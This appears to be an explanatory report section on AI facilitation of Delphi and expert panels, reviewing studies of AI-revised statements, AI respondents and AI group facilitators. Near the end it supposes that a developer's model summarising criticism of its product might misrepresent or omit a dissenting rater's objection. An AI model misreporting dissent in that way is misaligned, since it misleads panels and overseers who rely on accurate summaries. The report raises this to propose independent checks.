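An AI system could prepare the feedback, remind people to respond and ask for missing details. Nello compared AI and human facilitators on one part of this work, rewriting statements that didn't get enough agreement. Fifty panelists, randomly divided into two groups, rated 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the group agreed with it. People rewrote the failed statements for one group, and an AI system rewrote those for the other, using the panelists' comments and supporting documents. Two researchers checked every AI revision.

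| Revised by | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Failed statements that later passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with human checks | 13 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 11 of 15 |
| People | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 6 of 8 |

The AI group's larger rise mostly reflects its lower starting point, since about three-quarters of the failed statements in each group later passed. Nello concludes that the AI system substantially reduced manual work, but the trial measured neither time nor cost.

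It also measured consensus rather than correctness, and an editor can increase consensus by making a statement vaguer. A panel rating a treatment plan can't reword the plan, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI facilitator would help the panel notice a wrong dose.

Speed and Metwally's hybrid model instead uses AI as a separate respondent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and six senior experts answered the same questionnaire in a single round, and a human facilitator compared the answers. In a study of endurance training, the experts reached consensus on 132 of 143 items. In a study of strength training, 94 of 159 topics counted as "conditional consensus", meaning the ratings varied but the facilitator judged the reasons compatible. A different facilitator might well have judged some of them differently.

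Gemini also matched published expert conclusions on 38 of 40 points, although the paper's discussion section reports 84% agreement on 32 points. The researchers had told it to use only earlier sources, but it may have learned the conclusions in training. As in Nello's trial, the results measure agreement.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, did measure correctness. They gave 138 groups of three people a hiring task in which each member knew facts about the candidates that the others did not. A group could tell which candidate was best only if its members pooled these facts, much as the treatment-plan panel needs to hear what the fifth rater knows. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the text chat, summarised it, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when the group agreed too quickly. The facilitator did not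 know the facts about the candidates or which one was best.

All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of those without. This is encouraging, but a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to agree. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two had already chosen correctly. The members also talked openly, unlike those of a Delphi panel, and no group had a human facilitator for comparison. In an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) found that an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but did not improve their decisions.

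A developer also has a conflict of interest when it uses its own model to summarise a panel's criticism of its product. Even if nobody intends to mislead, a model that learned the old dose limit might describe the fifth rater's objection as a misunderstanding or leave it out.

A second AI is not an independent check on the summary. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared AI models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 64–74% of the time, versus 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

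Careful instructions may help. Under one set of instructions in *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), a study of discussions between AI systems, the AI moderator must keep every distinct point and merge only near-duplicates. It must not rank points, add facts or seek consensus. These are good rules for any facilitator, but someone still has to check that the model follows them.

A panel of five can mostly avoid the problem, because a person can merge five short notes in a few minutes. Larger panels may need an AI summary. If so, the summarizing model should come from a different developer than the model being judged, and each rater should confirm that the summary states their point correctly before anyone else reads it. Someone with no stake in the result should also compare a sample of summaries with the original notes, starting with objections that only one rater raised.
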